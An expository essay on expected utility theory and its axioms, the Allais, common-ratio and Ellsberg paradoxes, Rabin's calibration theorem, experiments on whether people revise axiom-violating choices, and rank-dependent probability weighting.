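# Non-expected-utility theories and the rationality of probability weighting

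## Expected utility and the axioms behind it

Decision theory studies choice between options whose results are uncertain. Its standard account is expected utility theory, which says that an agent should assign each possible outcome a number for how good it is, multiply that number by the outcome's probability, and prefer the option with the highest total. Each outcome then counts in proportion to its probability. Rival theories relax that proportion, so that an agent may, for instance, give extra weight to the worse outcomes. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1950s over whether choosing this way is a mistake. Much of the argument concerns a handful of axioms, which are conditions on preferences that look much weaker than the formula but together amount to it.

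The rule was first applied to money. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Lara Buchak traces it to Blaise Pascal's letters to Pierre Fermat on how to split the pot when a game of chance stops early. Pascal valued each player's position at its expected winnings. This is poor general advice. Nobody should stake their last dollar on an even chance of $2 if losing it means going hungry, and most people would take $100 over a coin flip between $50 and $150 without seeming irrational. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replied that money brings less satisfaction the more of it one already has, and that a gambler should average the satisfaction rather than the money. He measured satisfaction by the logarithm of total wealth. Later theorists let the measure differ from person to person and apply to any outcome, and this personal measure is now called "utility".

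### Lotteries and expected utility

A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a known probability. In symbols, L = {x₁, p₁; x₂, p₂; …; xₙ, pₙ} yields outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ, and the probabilities sum to 1. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome, and a lottery can have other lotteries as prizes. "L ≽ M" means that the agent finds L at least as good as M, "L ≻ M" that it finds L strictly better, and "L ∼ M" that it is indifferent. A utility function u gives each outcome a real number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The expected utility of L is

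EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Suppose an agent has utility 0 for getting nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. A 60% chance of $1 million, with nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. A 25% chance of $5 million has an expected utility of 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.5. So the agent prefers the chance of $1 million, even though the other lottery has about twice the expected payout ($1.25 million against $600,000). The agent's caution comes entirely from its utilities, since the next $4 million adds only as much utility as the first $1 million.

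### The four axioms

Few people could tell by introspection whether $5 million is worth exactly twice as much to them as $1 million. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that they need not. If an agent's preferences between lotteries meet four conditions, then there is a utility function whose expectation those preferences maximise, and the preferences themselves are enough to find it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) states the conditions in roughly this form:

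- Completeness: for all L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then there is a probability p such that M ∼ {L, p; N, 1 − p}. Some mixture of the better and the worse lottery is exactly as good as the one in between.
- Independence: for all L, M and N, and every p greater than 0 and at most 1, L ≽ M if and only if {L, p; N, 1 − p} ≽ {M, p; N, 1 − p}. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, at the same probability, leaves the preference between them unchanged.

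The proof also assumes that a lottery over lotteries is equivalent to the simple lottery with the same final probabilities. For example, a 50% chance of a 50% chance of a prize is equivalent to a 25% chance of the prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists this technical assumption separately.

Each of the four axioms can be disputed. Completeness holds automatically if a preference is only a disposition to choose, since the agent must choose something, but there may be gaps if a preference is a judgement that one thing is better. The same encyclopedia entry gives a possible gap, the comparison between two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. Many philosophers, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that an agent could fill such gaps without violating the other axioms. Against continuity, some people insist that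 they would accept no chance of death, however small, for $10. The usual reply is that the same people would accept the small risk of crossing a road to pick up a $10 bill.

Most of the later argument is about the independence axiom, which has an intuitive justification. Suppose an agent picks between lotteries L and M, and a coin toss decides whether it gets the lottery it picked (heads) or N (tails). Its pick makes no difference on tails, so it should pick as if the coin had landed heads, and N should not affect the decision. This reasoning would fail for goods that are consumed together, since a diner's preference between red and white wine may well depend on the main course. But the prizes of a lottery exclude each other. An agent that gets N does not also get L, so there seems to be nothing for N to complement or clash with.

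### How independence leads to the formula

The average in expected utility is derived from axioms that do not involve averages. Let B be the best outcome and W the worst, with B ≻ W.

1. A greater chance of B is better. Compare a 30% chance of B with a 25% chance of B, with W otherwise in both cases. Both lotteries contain a 25% chance of B and a 70% chance of W. They differ only in the remaining 5%, which goes to B in one and to W in the other. Since B ≻ W, independence makes the 30% lottery strictly better. The same reasoning covers any two probabilities.

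2. Every outcome has an equivalent in chances of B. By continuity, for each outcome x there is a probability at which the agent is indifferent between x for sure and a lottery that gives B with that probability and W otherwise. Step 1 guarantees that there is only one such probability. Call it u(x). Then u(B) = 1 and u(W) = 0.

3. The equivalents can stand in for the outcomes. Take any lottery L and replace x₁ with its equivalent from step 2. The rest of L stays as it was and plays the part of the common third lottery, so by independence the agent is indifferent between the old L and the new one. Do the same for x₂, and so on down the list. At the end the only final prizes are B and W.

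4. Now add up the chances of B. They come to p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ). By step 1 the agent prefers whichever lottery has the larger sum, and this sum is the expected utility.

The agent from the earlier example is indifferent between $1 million for sure and an even chance of $5 million or nothing. So a 60% chance of $1 million is as good to the agent as a 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% chance of $5 million, which is better than a 25% chance of $5 million.

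In the final sum each probability appears once, multiplied by a constant, which is what makes preferences linear in probability. Shifting one percentage point from nothing to $5 million adds the same expected utility whether it raises the chance of winning from 0% to 1%, from 50% to 51% or from 99% to 100%. A theory that passes probabilities through a weighting function before multiplying lacks this linearity.

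Step 3 is the most important step, and it requires independence. Without independence, an agent might be indifferent between $1 million and an even chance of $5 million when comparing the two on their own, yet refuse to replace the $1 million with that chance when it is one of several prizes in a lottery. The agent's preferences might still be orderly, but no fixed number would measure what $1 million contributes to every lottery that contains it.

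### The triangle of lotteries

When there are only three outcomes, such as nothing, $1 million and $5 million, the result can be shown in a diagram. The horizontal axis shows the probability of nothing, x, and the vertical axis shows the probability of $5 million, y. The probability of $1 million is 1 − x − y. Every lottery over these outcomes is a point in a right-angled triangle, with $1 million for sure at the right angle, nothing for sure at the other end of the base, and $5 million for sure at the top. An indifference curve joins lotteries that the agent finds equally good.

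A mixture of two lotteries lies on the straight line between them. Suppose L ∼ M. Independence implies that mixing each with M at the same probability preserves the indifference, so {L, p; M, 1 − p} is as good as {M, p; M, 1 − p}, which is M. Every point on the line from L to M is therefore as good as M, and the indifference curve through them is straight.

If we mix L and M in the same proportion with a third lottery N that is not on that line, the two mixtures, L′ and M′, must again be equally good. L′ lies the same fraction of the way from N to L as M′ does from N to M, so the segment from L′ to M′ is a shrunken copy of the segment from L to M and parallel to it. Since this holds for every N and every fraction, all the indifference curves in the triangle are parallel straight lines.

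The formula agrees. Writing u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million, the expected utility at the point (x, y) is

u₁ − x(u₁ − u₀) + y(u₅ − u₁),

and along a line where this stays constant the slope is (u₁ − u₀) / (u₅ − u₁). With utilities 0, 1 and 2 the slope is 1: an extra percentage point of risk of getting nothing takes one extra point of $5 million to make up for it. The 60% chance of $1 million sits at (0.4, 0), and the indifference line through it meets the sloping edge of the triangle at (0.7, 0.3), which is the 30% chance of $5 million from before. An agent with utilities 0, 1 and 1.5 has lines of slope 2. It is more cautious, and equally so everywhere in the triangle.

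One indifference between a sure $1 million and a mixture of the other two outcomes therefore determines every preference in the triangle, so the theory is easy to test. An agent whose indifference lines are steeper in one region than in another violates it. The famous example is the pattern of choices that Maurice Allais described in 1953, which no assignment of utilities to the three outcomes can reproduce.

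### Savage and the sure-thing principle

Most choices do not come with stated probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage therefore replaced lotteries with acts, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world. For example, breaking a sixth egg into the bowl gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined one if it is rotten. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics* (first published in 1954), introduces his counterpart of independence with a businessman considering buying a property shortly before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew that the Republican was going to win, and also if he knew that the Democrat was, so he should buy without knowing who will win.

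Savage did not adopt that reasoning as an axiom as it stands, because it speaks of what the businessman would do if he *knew* something, and knowledge has no place among the basic terms of the system. His formal postulate mentions only preferences between acts. Write f_E h for the act that gives the results of f if the event E happens and the results of h if it does not. The principle compares four acts:

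| Act | If E happens | If E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| f_E h | result of f | result of h |
| g_E h | result of g | result of h |
| f_E j | result of f | result of j |
| g_E j | result of g | result of j |

Let f_E h be the act that gives the outcomes of f if event E occurs and those of h otherwise. The sure-thing principle states that f_E h ≽ g_E h if and only if f_E j ≽ g_E j. If two acts have the same outcomes in some states, the preference between them does not depend on what those outcomes are. The principle applies the idea behind independence to events instead of stated probabilities.

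The principle is plausible only if the choice of act does not affect how likely E is. A smoker who divides the future into "I live long" and "I die early", and then compares smoking with quitting within each case, will find smoking better in both, even though quitting makes a long life more likely. If acts and states are independent in this sense and Savage's remaining axioms hold, the agent's preferences determine both a probability function and a utility function. The probabilities come from preferences between bets, since someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails must think heads more likely.

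### What the utility numbers mean

The derivation above set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, but the agent's preferences did not require those values. The utilities 0, 0.5 and 1 describe the same agent as 0, 1 and 2, or 10, 11 and 12. In general, if the expectation of u represents an agent's preferences, so does the expectation of u′ = au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function's expectation does. Utility is therefore unique up to scale and zero point. Temperature scales are related in the same way, since converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32.

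Ratios of utility differences stay the same under every such change. The agent's step from $1 million to $5 million is therefore as large as the step from nothing to $1 million on any of these scales, and the slope of the lines in the triangle is also a ratio of this kind. Ratios of the utilities themselves depend on the scale, so $5 million can't be called "twice as good" as $1 million just because their utilities are 2 and 1, which could equally be 12 and 11. The numbers also don't allow comparisons between people. Two travellers may rank three holidays identically and accept all the same gambles among them, even if one would be delighted with the best of the three and the other considers it merely the least bad.

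Expected utility requires more than a ranking of outcomes, because averages depend on the distances between utilities. An even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 has an average of 3, while an even chance of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the order of the outcomes unchanged but raises the second average to 5, which reverses the ranking of the lotteries. Preferences between lotteries determine these distances, but only on the assumption that the agent weights outcomes by their probabilities. If an agent is indifferent between $1 million and an even chance of $5 million or nothing, the utility of $1 million is set halfway between the utilities of nothing and $5 million because the theory gives an even chance a weight of exactly one half.

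Theorists disagree about what, if anything, the distances between utilities measure. On one view, which Buchak calls formalism, utility is only a convenient summary of preferences. Many decision theorists of the mid-twentieth century held this view, and many economists still do. On the other view, psychological realism, utility corresponds to something in the agent's mind, such as strength of desire. Allais held a version of this view. A realist may still think that preferences partly define strength of desire, or that they are only evidence for it, alongside introspection.

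Realists and formalists differ over what the theory demands. An agent's desires for nothing, $1 million and $5 million might really have strengths 0, 1 and 2, while its choices maximise the expectation of 0, 1 and 1.5. Its preferences would satisfy all four axioms. A formalist has no complaint, since for a formalist the utilities are 0, 1 and 1.5. A realist can object that the agent is averaging the wrong numbers. Buchak therefore separates two norms that the slogan "maximise expected utility" runs together. The first is to maximise the expectation of the utility function you have. The second requires only that there be some utility function whose expectation you maximise, and the axioms are equivalent only to this second norm. A realist can also ask, as a formalist hardly can, whether an agent's caution must always depend on how much it wants the prizes or could be a separate attitude to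 risk.

### Describing choices and judging them

Savage pointed out that his axioms can be read empirically, as predictions of how people (or animals) behave, or normatively, as something like the laws of logic. He thought them crude as predictions, though useful within limits, and mainly used them "to police my own decisions for consistency". If most people violate independence, the descriptive theory is false, but the normative theory may be unaffected, just as common fallacies do not refute logic.

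Buchak adds a further use of expected utility theory, which she calls interpretive and traces to Frank Ramsey's 1926 work. An interpreter assumes that an agent roughly maximises expected utility and infers its beliefs and desires from its choices. If the agent occasionally departs from the axioms, the interpreter can still take the closest set of preferences that satisfies them and treat the departures as mistakes. Systematic departures are harder to handle because the agent may be following some other rule, in which case an interpreter who treats them as mistakes will attribute to it desires that it does not have.

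Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved a representation theorem, which states that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if they maximise the expectation of some utility function. Anyone whose preferences depart from expected utility therefore violates at least one axiom, and anyone who considers such a departure rational must deny that rationality requires all of the axioms. The theorem does not show that the agent calculates anything, that the utility function measures the agent's desires, or that a rational agent must obey the axioms.

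*Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* counts representation theorems as the most compelling arguments for maximising expected utility because they start from minimal and plausible constraints. That is a fair reason, but the arguments are only as good as the constraints. Given the other axioms, independence is equivalent to linearity in probability, so someone who doubts that outcomes must count in strict proportion to their probabilities already has a reason to doubt independence. The axiom therefore needs separate support. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson seeks it in money pumps, which are series of offers that lead an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. He finds such arguments compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence, but finds only something close to one for continuity.

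Savage claimed less for the axioms. He admitted that he did not see how to refute someone who cheerfully breaks them because they offend his taste. He could offer only his own experience. When he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt much the same discomfort as when he caught himself in a contradiction, and found it easy to give up one of the preferences. Most people probably feel the same about circular preferences. Independence is harder to defend this way, because many people accept it in the abstract but see nothing wrong with breaking it when faced with particular lotteries.

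## Choices that expected utility cannot represent

The most famous lotteries of this kind come from the French economist Maurice Allais, who put them to colleagues at a Paris conference in 1952 and published them the following year. The amounts vary from one retelling to the next. In a common dollar version, a person chooses between L1 and L2 and then, as a separate matter, between L3 and L4:

- L1: $1 million for sure.
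- L2: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- L3: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- L4: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose L1 and L4. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak gives the reasoning of a chooser she calls Maurice. With L3 and L4, he may go home with nothing whichever he picks, and his chances of winning differ by only one percentage point, so he chooses the bigger prize. But L1 guarantees him $1 million, and a chance of $5 million does not compensate him for losing that guarantee.

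### Why no utilities fit

Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If L1 has a higher expected utility than L2, then

u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁ + 0.01u₀, and so 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀.

If L4 has a higher expected utility than L3, then

0.10u₅ + 0.90u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀, and so 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁.

The two results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are. An expected utility maximiser with utilities 0, 1 and 2 takes L2 and L4, while one with utilities 0, 1 and 1.05, who places little value on the extra $4 million, takes L1 and L3.

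The triangle of lotteries shows the same thing. L1 is at the right angle, (0, 0), and L2 is at (0.01, 0.10), so the line between them has a slope of 10, as does the line from L3 at (0.89, 0) to L4 at (0.90, 0.10). An agent prefers L1 to L2 if its indifference lines are steeper than 10, and L4 to L3 if they are flatter than 10. Under expected utility the lines are equally steep everywhere, so it cannot represent both preferences. Maurice's lines are steeper near the right angle, where he has a guaranteed prize to lose, than near the corner where he will probably get nothing.

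A draw from a hundred numbered tickets makes it clear which axiom he breaks:

| Ticket | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1M | nothing | $1M | nothing |
| 2–11 | $1M | $5M | $1M | $5M |
| 12–100 | $1M | $1M | nothing | nothing |

On tickets 12 to 100, L1 and L2 pay the same, and so do L3 and L4. On the other eleven tickets L1 is identical to L3, and L2 to L4. By the sure-thing principle, anyone who prefers L1 to L2 should therefore prefer L3 to L4.

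A second pattern, the common-ratio effect, involves only two prizes. Suppose a person prefers $1 million for sure to a one-half chance of $3 million. Multiplying both chances by two thirds gives a choice between a two-thirds chance of $1 million and a one-third chance of $3 million, and the same person may now prefer the chance of $3 million. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference requires u($1M) > ½u($3M). The second requires ⅓u($3M) > ⅔u($1M), which is the same as ½u($3M) > u($1M). Again, no utilities satisfy both. Multiplying the chances by two thirds mixes each option with a one-third chance of nothing, so the pattern violates independence directly.

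It is easy to read these cases as findings about human psychology, but Allais did not mean them that way. Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, stresses that Allais was writing about "the rational man" and not "the real man", and that he cared less about the rationality of single choices than about the rationality of the person who makes them. So read, the lotteries are a counterexample to independence as a norm, and they succeed only if a sensible person could stand by both choices. (Some defenders of expected utility agree that a sensible person could, but count the regret of missing a sure million as part of the outcome.)

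### Two reasons for the same caution

Maurice likes L1 for its guaranteed minimum, which is a feature of the whole lottery and not of any one prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls concern for such features global sensitivity, and illustrates it with two coffee drinkers. One loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. The other enjoys each of the first several cups as much as the one before, but would give up a guaranteed cup only for a chance at something very valuable. Both would choose one cup for sure over a coin flip between none and two.

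Expected utility theory can represent this preference only by giving the second cup less utility than the first. That is correct for the drinker who cannot tolerate a second cup, but it looks wrong for the other, who enjoys the second cup as much as the first. If no cups, one cup and two cups are worth 0, 1 and 2 to her, the sure cup and the coin flip have the same expected utility, so with those values the theory cannot represent her preference for the sure cup.

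A realist about utility will object to giving the same utilities to two people who choose alike, while a formalist may see no harm in it. But the two drinkers' other choices will differ. If each is offered an 11% chance of one cup or a 10% chance of two, the drinker who can only manage one cup takes the 11% chance. Neither option guarantees the other drinker a cup, so she may well try for two. Expected utility can still represent her choices if the second cup adds less utility than the first but more than a tenth as much. But if she also prefers one cup for sure to a lottery with a 10% chance of two cups, an 89% chance of one and a 1% chance of none, she has made the Allais choices with coffee, and no utilities fit. Buchak therefore thinks that an agent's reasons matter even to someone who cares only about representing preferences, because a wrong account of the reasons behind one choice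 leads to wrong predictions about others.

### Rabin's calibration theorem

The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if caution comes only from the curve of the utility function, a small amount of it over small sums implies an enormous amount over large ones. If an expected-utility maximizer would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, whatever its wealth, it must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

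The argument assumes only that an extra dollar never becomes more valuable as wealth grows, and for these figures it is short:

1. Since the agent turns down the small bet, the next $110 is worth no more to it than the last $100 it already has.
2. Its last $110 is worth at least 1.1 times its last $100, because the additional $10 comes from a lower level of wealth, where each dollar counts for at least as much. So every $110 of wealth is worth at most 10/11 of the $110 just below it.
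3. Call the value of the next $110 one unit. Then all possible gains together are worth at most 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units.
4. Going down, nine steps of $110 cost at least 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁹, or about 14.9 units. A loss of $1,000 therefore outweighs any gain.

Rabin also shows that an agent that always turns down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,050 must turn down an even chance of losing $20,000 or gaining any sum. The agent need not be this cautious at every level of wealth. If it turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever its lifetime wealth is below $350,000, then at $340,000 it will turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670. Plenty of people refuse the small bets, but hardly anyone would refuse the larger ones.

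Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, replies that "whatever its wealth" is a stronger condition than it looks. An economist who fits one utility curve to a whole market of rich and poor people may well need it. But for one person's present preferences, nearly all of those wealth levels are hypothetical. Armendt says that he might turn down the $100/$110 bet today but would take it if he had $100,000 more, in which case the theorem does not apply to him. He suspects that the limited-range version fails in the same way, since a range wide enough to produce the absurd result probably includes wealth levels at which the person would accept the bet.

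The reply works for people like Armendt, but not for anyone who would still be cautious about small bets after a large inheritance. Armendt does not claim that the shape of the utility function explains all risk aversion. The reply also does not apply to the Allais lotteries, which involve no assumption about other levels of wealth.

Theories that weight probabilities can escape the theorem for even-chance bets, but a similar problem arises at other odds. Take an agent that values every dollar equally but gives an even chance of the better result a weight of only one quarter. It refuses the $100/$110 bet but will risk losing $1,000 at the same odds if the possible gain exceeds $3,000. If a 71% chance gets a weight of about one half, however, the four steps above apply to bets at those odds. An agent that always refuses a 71% chance of gaining $110 against a 29% chance of losing $100 must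 then refuse the same odds of gaining any sum against losing $1,000. Zvi Safra and Uzi Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, proved similar results for a wide range of theories by assuming that the agent refuses small bets even when it already faces other risks.

The theorem is good evidence that curvature alone does not explain caution over small sums, but it is weaker evidence for probability weighting than it first appears. Rabin suspected that part of the explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one likes an equal gain.

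### How common the patterns are

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made the Allais pattern famous among psychologists with *Prospect Theory* (1979). They asked 72 people about hypothetical prizes in Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical family's net income was about 3,000 pounds a month. In the first choice, 82% chose 2,400 pounds for sure over a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, 83% chose a 33% chance of 2,500 over a 34% chance of 2,400. Kahneman and Tversky also tested the common-ratio effect on 95 people. Of these, 80% preferred 3,000 pounds for sure to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000, although both chances had been divided by four.

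Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 questions in 2020 with 4,098 people in 19 countries, again with hypothetical money. Most of the original results held up, though many were weaker.

Results vary across other designs. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, pooled 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when experimenters state the lotteries as plain lists of probabilities rather than as lotteries within lotteries. In some designs the opposite pattern is more common. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) examined 143 designs and 14,909 observations and found that the effect is more likely when the experimenter scales the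 chances down a long way. *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* adds that reversed choices are common when the scaling is mild. The example of $1 million and $3 million uses mild scaling, multiplying the chances by two thirds, so it shows which choices expected utility forbids but not what most people would choose.

Some inconsistent pairs will be mistakes. On the simplest account of error, a careless person is about as likely to choose L2 and L3 as L1 and L4, so experimenters check whether one pair is more common than the other. Often one is, but which one and by how much depend on the prizes and how the choices are presented. A theory of how people choose has to explain this variation, but it matters less for Allais's purpose, because he needed only some people to make the choices deliberately and have good reasons for them.

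### Second thoughts

Savage made the Allais choices when Allais first gave him the problem. Later he arranged the lotteries by ticket, as in the table above, switched from L4 to L3, and decided that he had "corrected an error". Experiments can test whether other people would do the same.

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether counterarguments would change the choices of 29 subjects in a version of the Allais problem. After choosing, subjects who had violated the sure-thing principle read an argument for it, and those who had complied read Allais's argument for violating it. All of them then chose again, and violating the principle remained the most common response.

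The sample was tiny and the payoffs were hypothetical, but later experimenters got much the same result from 147 subjects who chose for real payments. About 41% violated the principle both before and after reading the arguments, though many subjects changed their choices. At first, similar numbers violated it in each direction, so there was no Allais effect. After the arguments, 50 subjects showed the Allais pattern and only 11 the reverse. Savage's argument had persuaded many of those with the reverse pattern, for which nobody has offered much of a defence, while Allais's argument had persuaded 31 of the 87 who had complied.

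In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) reached a conclusion closer to Savage's without arguing with their subjects. They first showed 110 laboratory subjects abstract rules, drawn with coloured circles in place of lotteries, and asked which rules they wanted used to make a choice for them. Six of the rules were standard axioms, including independence, and six were their opposites, included to detect subjects who would agree to anything. The subjects then chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Finally, they were shown where their choices had broken a rule they had adopted, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave things as they were. Real money depended on every stage.

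When independence was presented in the abstract, 83% of the subjects adopted it and 14% adopted its opposite. But three quarters of those who adopted independence later violated it. The table shows how they responded, along with the results of an online version with 500 participants.

| Response to a conflict | All six axioms, laboratory | Independence, laboratory | Independence, online | Opposite of independence, online |
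|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the lottery choices to fit the rule | 47% | 34% | 31% | 31% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 16% | 24% | 22% |
| Left the conflict | 37% | 47% | 40% | 41% |

Across the six axioms together, people who resolved a conflict usually kept the axiom and changed their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore suggest that many violations are mistakes by the chooser's own standards. The case for independence is much weaker. The online participants treated independence and its opposite almost identically, although the experimenters had designed the opposite to be unappealing. If people revise their choices to fit an absurd rule as readily as to fit independence, their revisions are weak evidence that independence appeals to them. Online participants with above-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were also about as likely to drop independence (30%) as to change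 their choices (27%).

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time. Subjects revised their choices to fit an axiom more often than to fit its opposite for only two of the six axioms: transitivity and the rule that an option chosen from a larger menu should still be chosen from a smaller one that contains it. They found no such difference for independence. They suggest that rules involving mixtures are harder to apply, so people may not see the violation even when someone points it out.

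Results for another axiom, which forbids choosing a dominated lottery, give that explanation some support. One lottery dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Almost nobody defends choosing the dominated lottery, yet subjects left 49% of their conflicts with this axiom unresolved. So while some of the subjects behind the 47% for independence may have agreed with Allais, others were probably tired or confused, and the figure is not a count of considered rejections.

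The rule closest to the Allais case is what Nielsen and Rehbeck call branch independence, in effect the sure-thing principle applied to lotteries. Subjects changed their choices in 55% of conflicts with this rule and never simply dropped it. But there were only 22 such conflicts, and Bayle and colleagues' preferred test shows no reliable difference between branch independence and the opposite rule.

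Asking people to reconsider their choices sometimes brings them closer to expected utility. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students hypothetical questions about retirement investments, pointed out where their choices had broken the theory's axioms, and let them choose again. They found that on average the new choices fitted almost all of the axioms better.

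Whether these choices are irrational depends on what a norm of choice is. Some economists hold that a violation is a mistake only if the person would correct it on understanding it. On that view, people who understand the sure-thing principle and still choose L1 and L4 are not irrational, and *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) accordingly treats deliberate violations as a sign that expected utility may be the wrong standard. Others will object that people also persist in fallacies after hearing a correct explanation, and that what most students choose cannot determine what is rational. That is true, but defenders of independence then need an argument that does not rest on its appeal to reflective people. Savage cited his discomfort at his own violations, and the experiments give reason to doubt that most people share it.

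### Ellsberg's urn

In all of these lotteries the chooser knows the probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg's urn, described in 1961, raises a separate problem about unknown probabilities. The urn holds 90 balls, 30 of them red and the other 60 black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow" for the same prize. If they simply prefer the likelier bet, the first preference implies that black has a probability below one third, and the second implies the same for yellow. Yet black and yellow together have a probability of two thirds. Probability weighting does not remove the conflict, because an agent who weights probabilities still prefers the likelier of two bets on the same prize. The usual remedies give up the assumption that the agent has a single probability for black. Choquet expected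 utility, for example, attaches weights directly to events and does not require the weights to be additive. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, black and yellow get a weight of 1/9 each but 2/3 together, while red gets 1/3 and "red or yellow" gets 4/9, which yields both of the usual preferences.

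## How probability weighting works

Bernoulli explained a gambler's caution by replacing amounts of money with utilities. It is natural to try the same thing with probabilities and replace each one with a weight. An agent would then value a lottery at

w(p₁)u(x₁) + w(p₂)u(x₂) + … + w(pₙ)u(xₙ),

where w is some increasing function with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. Psychologists were using formulas of this kind by the 1940s, and Kahneman and Tversky gave one a central place in their prospect theory of 1979. Unfortunately, the formula does not work.

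### Why single probabilities are the wrong thing to weight

Suppose that w(0.5) = 0.4 and utility equals dollars. A coin flip between $100 and $101 is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 101 = 80.4, while a sure $100 is worth 100. The agent therefore takes the sure $100, although the coin flip stochastically dominates it, since the flip cannot pay less and may pay more. Overweighting an even chance also leads the agent to choose a dominated lottery. If w(0.5) = 0.6, a coin flip between $98 and $99 is worth 118.2, so the agent prefers it to a sure $100, even though the flip always pays less.

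When each outcome's probability is weighted separately, only w(p) = p avoids violating stochastic dominance. *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance* (Wakker, 1989) explains this with a picture of moving columns. For any other increasing w, there are probabilities p₁ and p₂ for which w(p₁ + p₂) differs from w(p₁) + w(p₂). Suppose a lottery offers two different prizes with these probabilities, and the better prize is gradually lowered towards the other. As long as the prizes differ, their weights add up to w(p₁) + w(p₂). Once they are equal, they count as a single outcome with weight w(p₁ + p₂). If this single weight is larger, the lottery's value jumps up when the better prize falls to equal the worse one. If it is smaller, the value drops when the worse prize is raised to equal the better one.

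Kahneman and Tversky knew that probability weighting could lead their theory to favor dominated options. They proposed that people first edit their options and discard any that are obviously dominated, but this fix produces intransitive preferences. Such results may be acceptable in a descriptive theory, since people do sometimes choose dominated lotteries, but not in a theory of rational choice.

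### Weighting the steps up

The solution that most later theories share comes from Quiggin (1982), in *A theory of anticipated utility*. Put the outcomes in order from worst to best. The agent gets at least the worst outcome whatever happens, so the utility of that outcome counts in full. Each better outcome is a step up from the one below it, and the agent multiplies the size of the step by r of the probability of getting at least that much. With x₁ the worst outcome and xₙ the best, the value of the lottery is

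V(L) = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

With r(0.5) = 0.4, the coin flip between $100 and $101 is now worth 100 + 0.4 × 1 = 100.4, so the agent prefers it to a sure $100.

Collecting the terms that belong to each outcome turns the same sum into a weighted average:

V(L) = π₁u(x₁) + … + πₙu(xₙ), where πᵢ = r(pᵢ + … + pₙ) − r(pᵢ₊₁ + … + pₙ).

For the best outcome, πₙ is r(pₙ). The numbers πᵢ are called decision weights. They sum to r(1), which is 1, and they are all positive if r is strictly increasing, so improving any possible outcome improves the lottery. When two neighbouring outcomes become equal, their decision weights add up to the weight of the combined outcome, so the lottery's value does not jump. If r(p) = p, both formulas reduce to expected utility.

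One could equally well weight the probability of getting *at most* a given outcome. An agent that applies r to "at least" probabilities makes the same choices as one that applies 1 − r(1 − p) to "at most" probabilities. But the change turns a convex function into a concave one, so it helps to check which convention each graph uses before comparing them.

This theory, rank-dependent utility, comes in several versions. Menahem Yaari's "dual theory" of 1987 makes utility proportional to money, so all risk aversion comes from the weighting function r. Tversky and Kahneman adopted rank-dependent weights in 1992 for cumulative prospect theory, a revision of their earlier theory. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility uses the same formula that Quiggin developed to describe how people actually choose, but she offers it as an account of how a rational agent may choose.

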